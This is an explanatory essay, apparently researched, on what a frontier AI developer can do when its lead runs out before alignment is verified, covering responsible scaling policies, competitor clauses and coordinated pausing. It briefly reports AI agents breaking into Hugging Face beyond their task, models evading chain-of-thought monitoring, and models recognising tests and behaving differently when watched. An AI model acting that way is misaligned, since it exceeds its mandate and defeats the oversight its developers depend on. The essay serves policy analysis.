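# What a leading AI developer can do when its lead runs out before alignment is verified

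## The leader's problem when time runs short

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leader, or frontrunner, is the developer with the most capable system. Its lead is the time the nearest rival would need to match that system. If a developer with a four-month lead stops making progress, it can expect a rival to catch up in four months.

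A leader can use its lead to pull further ahead, or it can "spend the lead" by holding back work on new capabilities and giving the time to safety. The usual aim of spending it is verified alignment, which means having strong enough evidence to justify relying on a system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. If gathering that evidence takes longer than the lead lasts, the leader must go ahead on weaker evidence than it wanted, wait while a rival goes ahead, or find some way to change the terms of the competition.

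### Why verification takes months

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguished two meanings of alignment. Goal alignment is about whether a system tries to do its task and whose instructions it puts first when instructions conflict. Value alignment is about whether it keeps to a set of principles when its objectives are unclear or contradictory, or when someone is trying to trick it. Verifying alignment mostly concerns values, because the developer needs the system to behave the same way whether or not it notices that a person is supervising.

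Developers have two main ways of training for this, and Pachocki identifies a weakness in each. The first is to reward good conduct during training, usually by having another AI model grade each action against a written specification. This works well on average, but it depends on the training having covered situations like those the system meets later. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but still did other things well outside their task. The second is to shape the text a model learns from, so that it starts out with decent habits of reasoning. But later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend decent-sounding reasoning towards whatever reaches the goal.

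No satisfactory theory predicts which lessons will carry over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will produce one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check what models do. OpenAI mainly does this through chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the working notes a model writes as it reasons. The company tries not to reward or punish the content of those notes, so that training gives the model no reason to hide things in them. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. The notes are now mixed with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

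Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. In a study in the November 2026 *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a planted temptation. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there shows little about how it behaves elsewhere. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made that point about OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which she said could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

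All of this takes time. Evaluators have to build environments that look like real work, then read through what the model did in them. If they find a fault, the developers retrain the model and have to repeat at least some of the tests, because the retrained model may behave differently. Nobody has completed this process for a frontier system, so nobody knows how long it would take.

Pachocki concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He did not call present systems unusable, and he described real progress on Astra. A few days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter about future systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted him as writing that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning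 AI far beyond human ability, and is "not clearly on track to". These are expert opinions, not measurements, but they come from senior people at two competing companies, and no laboratory claims to have solved alignment.

### How long leads last

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on it for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. As of July 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, first place had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

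Seven weeks probably understates how much time a leading developer has. That figure measures how long a single model stays on top, so a company that replaces its own top model ends that model's stay without losing its lead. Another measure is the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 index points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a separate estimate of about 4.4 months by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By its figures, open models were also improving faster, doubling that length every 3.9 months, compared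 with 5.5 months for closed models.

The newest figures come from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), who counted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* the days open models took to match scores that proprietary models had already set. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap also depends on the skill measured. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap when he looked only at computer security.

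The leader's nearest rival is at least as close as the best open model, so about three to four months is a generous general estimate of the lead on released systems, though the lead can be longer in particular fields. Several companies are within that range. In mid-November the newsletter writer thezvi listed the top scores on a different index, Artificial Analysis, as 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, but differences in these scores can't be converted into months.

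Released systems don't include everything developers have built. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its rivals may have unreleased models too. A leader therefore has to estimate its lead from public scores and guesswork, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

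### When AI speeds up the research

A lead also depends on how fast rivals are moving, and their pace may be changing. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers.

The same newsletter writer, thezvi, reprinted the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had climbed an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not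 have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The researchers were confident that training compute, the computing power used to make a model, was not the cause, because its growth had not sped up. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research, with the AI mainly assisting people. They saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had shifted several times and they did not trust it much.

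Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but conceded that they make the work harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the measure itself is limited because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. A small blog, Bot Mutiny, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. This lower figure is arguably more useful to a leader worried about its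 rivals.

Even a doubling would imply a striking change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the report, reasoned as follows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", the better algorithms that get more out of each unit of compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to supply all the extra speed. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to growth. Then doubling the total means tripling the growth of the multipliers. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.
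2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. If both count equally, in the simple formula economists call Cobb-Douglas, output rises with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the output from the same experiments then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost must keep growing just to hold the new pace. That takes her to roughly ten times.

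She calls the result very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, so the match is little support for her result. The chain also depends on the assumption in its second step. If experiments count for more than labour, the boost would have to be larger.

OpenAI's figures point the same way, though more modestly. Its November *Research acceleration* update reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with people still central to the work. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra interprets the METR findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. A companion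 piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's July models had passed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

A leader that pauses for a month may eventually lose more than a month of its lead. Today, Rodriguez explains, competitors gain about a month on a developer that pauses for a month. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research, the competitor might make several months' worth of progress in that time.

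### An invented leader, six months short

Suppose a developer is 4 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs 10 more months to verify its next system. If it spends its whole lead on verification, the rival will catch up with 6 months of that work still to do. The 4-month lead is close to current measurements, but the 10-month verification time is invented for this example.

The rival's arrival date is one thing that could change. The rival has 4 months of work left at its normal pace. At half speed, that work takes 8 months and the leader is only 2 months short. At 40% of normal speed, it takes 10 months and the shortfall disappears. If AI instead doubles the rival's pace, the lead shrinks to 2 months and the shortfall grows to 8.

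Verification could also get quicker, through better methods, more people or help from AI. If AI halved both numbers, the leader would have 2 months but need 5, leaving it 3 months short. Verification may not keep up, however. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Pachocki notes that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Whether a system would behave well unwatched is very hard to measure. But he also observes that past advances in alignment and monitoring were tied to general AI progress, so a developer that stopped all capability work might also slow its verification.

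If neither number changes enough, the remaining option is to reduce the harm that follows if the leader or the rival goes ahead without verifying alignment. Limiting what the system can reach and who can use it could help. Waiting is also risky, because Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. A leader that pauses alone may also lose its lead to someone less careful.

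Every option therefore works on the rivals' arrival, the length of verification or the harm from going ahead unverified, and some work on more than one. Developers have promised, proposed or tried these:

- delaying only for as long as the lead lasts (harm, since the system gets 4 months of checking before it goes ahead);
- promising to pause if named rivals pause too (rivals' arrival);
- stopping first, with stated terms for resuming (rivals' arrival);
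- giving up the race to assist a rival (rivals' arrival and length of verification);
- giving governments evidence of danger (rivals' arrival);
- asking for binding law (rivals' arrival);
- releasing the system under heavier safeguards (harm);
- publishing a plan that combines several of these (potentially all three).

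## Anthropic's rule that a promised delay ends with the lead

A developer that delays only while it has a lead can get back whatever it gives up. Anthropic adopted this kind of rule in February 2026 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Until then, the policy had contained a stronger promise.

### From 2023 to version 3.4

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise, and its summary made no exception for a race with other developers.

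The versions in between did not change the promise. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each danger threshold. Version 2.1, of March 2025, split the threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 2.2, of May 2025, dropped the requirement that Anthropic's security withstand sophisticated insiders.

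In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The policy then in force, which Anthropic replaced entirely two weeks later, would have required it to respond to a crossing by writing a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model.

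Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides safety measures into plans the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For AI that automates AI research, the company's own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and regular alignment assessments. The industry recommendation is much stricter and comes close to requiring verified alignment. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its models have not picked up dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should allow for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence.

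Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", says when Anthropic will delay its own work to meet that higher standard. Its three rows have kept the same wording since February, although Anthropic has updated the policy four times:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified what counts as doubling the pace of progress, and added a sentence on pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover.
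- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) revised the threshold for automated research again. It also let Anthropic limit its fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

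There seems to have been no newer version by 12 November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) described the August risk report as the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reported that the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

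### The three rows of Appendix A

Two of the three rows apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects the "dramatic" acceleration described in the previous section.

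In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective scale by 9. Two normal years multiply it by 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold increase. The current rate must be double both the past rate and the rate Anthropic would now expect without AI's help, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The threshold is not met if AI is only keeping progress from slowing down.

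The ability to help someone design a new biological weapon doesn't by itself make a model "highly capable," so Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover that model. Anthropic does promise protections for such a model that are at least as strong as those it already uses.

| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
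| All competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

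When Anthropic is in the lead, it must delay only if it has clear evidence, but it can end the delay once it no longer believes its lead is significant, without having to show that a rival has caught up. Both conditions make it easier to go ahead than to wait.

The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If two close rivals had excellent safeguards and a third had poor ones, Anthropic would have no duty under that row to match the first two. It might still have to try to copy a particular measure, because the row on better safeguards applies even if only one competitor is ahead. For example, if a rival found an inexpensive and much better way to catch a model sabotaging code, Anthropic would have to try to adopt it but could release its own model before finishing.

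### Four months of lead, ten months of work

Suppose Anthropic is the hypothetical leader from the previous section. It is 4 months ahead, its next system is highly capable, and it needs 10 months to build a strong argument that the system is safe.

First, the duty to delay may never begin. It applies only if no competitor will "soon" develop a similar model, and Anthropic doesn't define "soon". If 4 months counts as soon, a company with a 4-month lead never has to delay.

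If the duty to delay does begin, each month of waiting uses up a month of the lead. Anthropic doesn't define a "significant" lead either. If it counts any lead as significant, it waits 4 months and goes ahead with 6 months of checking left. If it counts only leads of 2 months or more, it waits 2 months and goes ahead with 8 months of checking left.

Suppose the rival has caught up. If all close rivals can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic must keep delaying until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If even one can't, no row requires further delay.

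Anthropic addresses this gap in one sentence, added in version 3.1, which states that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The company called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence also states an inclination to pause, but it doesn't specify what would lead to a pause or how long one would last, so an outsider couldn't show that Anthropic had broken it. The company has sometimes held back voluntarily, and in November it postponed training its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

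Anthropic might decide that the industry's overall risk is high and defend going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway. The policy then requires its risk report to cover what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison with them affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can approve any other risk report themselves.

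That requirement is meaningful because few companies would want to publish a statement that their industry is imposing a high risk on everyone. But Anthropic publishes risk reports only every three to six months. It asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and it doesn't have to wait for their comments before it acts. In the example, readers might not learn why Anthropic went ahead until some time after it had done so.

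### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic gave up the older promise because the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one stops to build safeguards while others keep training and deploying systems with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems and loses much of its influence. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. When Anthropic published this argument, it said that the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

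In the example, the 2023 promise would have had Anthropic wait the full 10 months. A careless rival would have released its unverified system in month 4 and led the field alone for the next 6 months. Under the present rule, Anthropic could also go ahead in month 4, so the world would have two unverified systems, one of which had received 4 months of checking. The disagreement is over whether the second system adds more danger than having a more careful company at the frontier removes.

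The case for going ahead is strongest if safety research needs the latest models. Pachocki's observation that alignment has tended to advance along with general AI progress partly supports this. The case is also stronger if the company that pauses is much more careful than the one that overtakes it. Anthropic has to judge that about itself, and every developer has reason to think well of its own safeguards. The argument also assumes that a lone pause wouldn't persuade rivals or governments to slow down, and people who favour stopping first disagree with that assumption.

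Appendix A follows the same reasoning. Anthropic promises to delay when no rival is close enough to take the lead, or when all the close rivals are careful, because in neither case would a delay let a careless company set the pace. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close, since by this reasoning a delay would then do harm. But an extra unverified system could be most dangerous in that case, because a careless company would already have released one.

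### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop important promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many people still thought the company couldn't back out. According to this defence, the rewrite mostly corrected that misunderstanding, and a promise Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was never worth much.

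That is a good answer to the charge of deception, but not to the complaint that something valuable was lost. People make promises partly to make it harder to back out later, when keeping their word becomes difficult. A policy that the company can rewrite when competition gets tough offers little of that protection, and the warning in the earlier versions doesn't change that.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sided with Anthropic. Its researchers preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. They welcomed the new risk reports and published safety goals, though these still rely heavily on Anthropic reporting on itself. They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes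 and how those companies responded.

In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One was that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. This accurately describes the text for a developer whose rivals are close and careless. Calvin also objected to a comment Anthropic made after several companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place", which is a short version of the argument against pausing alone.

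Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing decisions that had cost the company something, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that the costs were substantial. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, which makes "strongly consider pausing" easier to believe. But they don't commit the company to making another such decision, least of all when a rival has caught up.

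### Who decides whether a lead exists

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that follow from it. The officer also makes the judgement calls when the policy's wording is unclear. Co-founder Sam McCandlish is the officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it doesn't require the same of the two people who decide. A long delay could cost the company a lot of money.

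They have to determine whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and whether any competitor is close behind.

Outsiders have examined the evidence on the first of these. Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, Zinner reports. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the estimates are this close to it and keep changing. As thezvi pointed out, they went from at least 1.5, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.9 in the six weeks before METR published its assessment in November.

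On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it thought had not met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic rely on expected progress, but outsiders can't check that expectation. Zinner notes that the company's redactions stopped METR from discussing its forecasts for future models, and that the investor filing doesn't identify the models or when Anthropic expects them.

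In the same filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. A delay is compulsory only if a highly capable model is imminent and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second requirement looks much harder to meet, because public measures put the lead at a few months. So on the published evidence, Anthropic could reach its most serious threshold without having to delay anything.

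Nobody outside Anthropic has checked its view of its competitors in the same way. METR studied Anthropic's data, which can't show what OpenAI or Google has yet to release. McCandlish said that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of AI progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. He meant policymakers and other observers, but Anthropic is also an outsider to its rivals' research. It concedes in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

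This uncertainty matters because the rule requires a delay only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads. If Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are, it doesn't have to delay, and if it can't tell how careful they are, it doesn't have to match them. A rule with the opposite default would require a delay until the company had clear evidence that a rival was about to catch up.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

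OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which makes a developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

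The OpenAI clause is stricter than Anthropic's in two respects and looser in one. In the example, a rival that catches up in month 4 without releasing anything ends Anthropic's duty to delay, while OpenAI would have to wait for a release. OpenAI also promises to remain safer than the company it is responding to, though staying somewhat safer than a very careless company is not a demanding standard. Anthropic makes no such promise when a careless rival catches up. However, Anthropic's row on careful competitors could require a long delay, and OpenAI's clause has no counterpart.

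Google DeepMind used vaguer language in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and said it might adopt them only if other developers did too. That wording included no test for deciding that rivals had fallen short and no minimum level of protection.

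These clauses can also trigger one another. If a small developer released a dangerous system without safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own protections in response without breaking its published policy. Anthropic might then have two competitors without strong safety measures, and under its own policy could drop its duty to match the careful ones that remained.

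## Promises to pause if rivals do the same

Competitor clauses let a developer do less when its rivals do less. A conditional pause uses the same dependence to slow everyone down, with a developer promising to stop specified work if named rivals stop too. This appeals to a leader because it preserves the lead. Suppose a developer is 4 months ahead and needs 10 months to verify its next system. If it and its rival both stop building, the leader finishes checking in month 10 and is still 4 months ahead.

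The rival wouldn't have to comply perfectly, since even at 40% of its normal speed it would not catch up before month 10. But a third company, 7 months behind, would catch up in month 7 if it never joined, so the pause has to cover everyone who could catch up in the time the leader needs.

### What the promise has to specify

A chief executive who says only "we'll stop if they stop" leaves open what sets off the pause, which activities stop, which rivals have to join, how anyone checks, and when work resumes. The company could later use any of these gaps to argue that its duty to pause never began.

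The most detailed attempt to fill them dates from 2023, before any company had made such a promise. Two researchers at GovAI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways into computer systems or helping to develop biological weapons. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
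3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably with an outside body overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. This may need to be higher than the threshold that set off the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

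Under this scheme, a failed test at any participating developer stops work at all of them, and each new failure starts another pause. This is narrower than a general moratorium, which would stop work whether or not anyone had found a danger.

Alaga and Schuett left others to decide how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models count as "similar". They wanted the bar for failure to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that it would miss a dangerous model. To judge similarity, they suggested comparing design, size, training data and computing power. A company that wanted to keep working could argue that its model was different enough to be exempt.

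The trigger also doesn't fully fit the leader's problem. Alaga and Schuett thought that alignment tests could trigger a pause too, but they designed the scheme around capabilities. A leader may have found nothing wrong with its model and still not have verified that it is aligned, so it would need a pause that starts when evidence of alignment is missing and ends when someone provides it.

They described four ways to run the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

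| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer | One company that refuses may be enough to cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together | A company can break the contract and pay |
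| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Legal requirement | Law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett thought developers should eventually be legally required to pause, but that a mutual auditor was the most promising compromise in the meantime. The auditor would apply the same tests to every company and could tell the others when one failed, so the companies wouldn't have to talk to each other. At the time, they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job.

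"Coordinated Pausing" acknowledges that it has no empirical evidence that its scheme would work. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing with that principle doesn't commit anyone to stopping when a competitor's model fails a test.

### From the protests to the July letter

In September 2025, protesters on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office demanded that Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he could be sure that every company and country would join, and he said he thought so. He did not set terms on which DeepMind itself would pause.

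In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, with governments and developers deciding together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. Companies might check one another during the pause. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the statement as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and argues that Anthropic will never have to keep it because one of those rivals will never slow down.

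A promise to pause if rivals do the same is empty if nobody works to bring that condition about, because a company can earn credit for a promise it never expects to carry out. The promise is a more serious commitment if the company also helps build the means of checking and enforcing a pause, because that makes it more likely that the company will have to stop.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement published on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories argued that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down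 alone, and that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what they had signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

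Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI both signed the open letter. OpenAI also published its own statement, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said it expected that frontier development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It did not say when that point would come or what it would then stop doing.

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

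On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which turned the general request into a proposal. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The law firm Holland & Knight sets out his three steps:

1. Independent evaluators get continuing, employee-like access to each frontier developer.
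2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They might limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

In the second step, companies could use checkpoints. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to meet specified alignment standards before its developer went further. This resembles the 2023 scheme, except that Amodei wanted development to slow down even when no model had failed a test.

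The third step has four levels, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, or slow overall development, up to a full pause.

Amodei said that when democratic countries act by themselves, pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Slowing by more than that, he argued, would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. His second step is therefore limited in the same way as Anthropic's own policy, but by the national lead instead of the company's. If Chinese developers are about 4 months behind, as the estimates for open-weight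 models suggest, a slowdown among democratic companies gives the example leader about 4 of the 10 months it needs. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes. Tighter controls on chip exports might extend it.

Amodei's main rivals answered within nine hours, but they agreed to less than the headlines implied. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this backed the argument without adopting a particular policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

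| Who | What they said they would do | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | Unconditional |
| OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators, following Anthropic | Unconditional, as far as Altman stated any terms |
| Anthropic | Limit the pace of development together with other companies | Conditional on their taking part and on government support |
| Musk | Nothing specific | Endorsement |
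| Hassabis | Nothing specific | Endorsement |
| Signatories of the July letter | Nothing themselves, but they asked the US government to act | Request |

The two unconditional promises concern inspection, and a company can keep them without slowing down. Nobody in September made the full promise the protesters had asked for, which was to stop if the others stopped. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be.

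David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know the companies wanted favourable regulation. The next section covers whether a company should accept that dare when its rivals might not follow.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would accept a complete pause even if everyone else did. In a second essay on 30 November, he again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that included them would address that concern. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi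 wants him to state plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which would clarify whether the lack of cooperation is what holds him back.

### Evaluators inside the company

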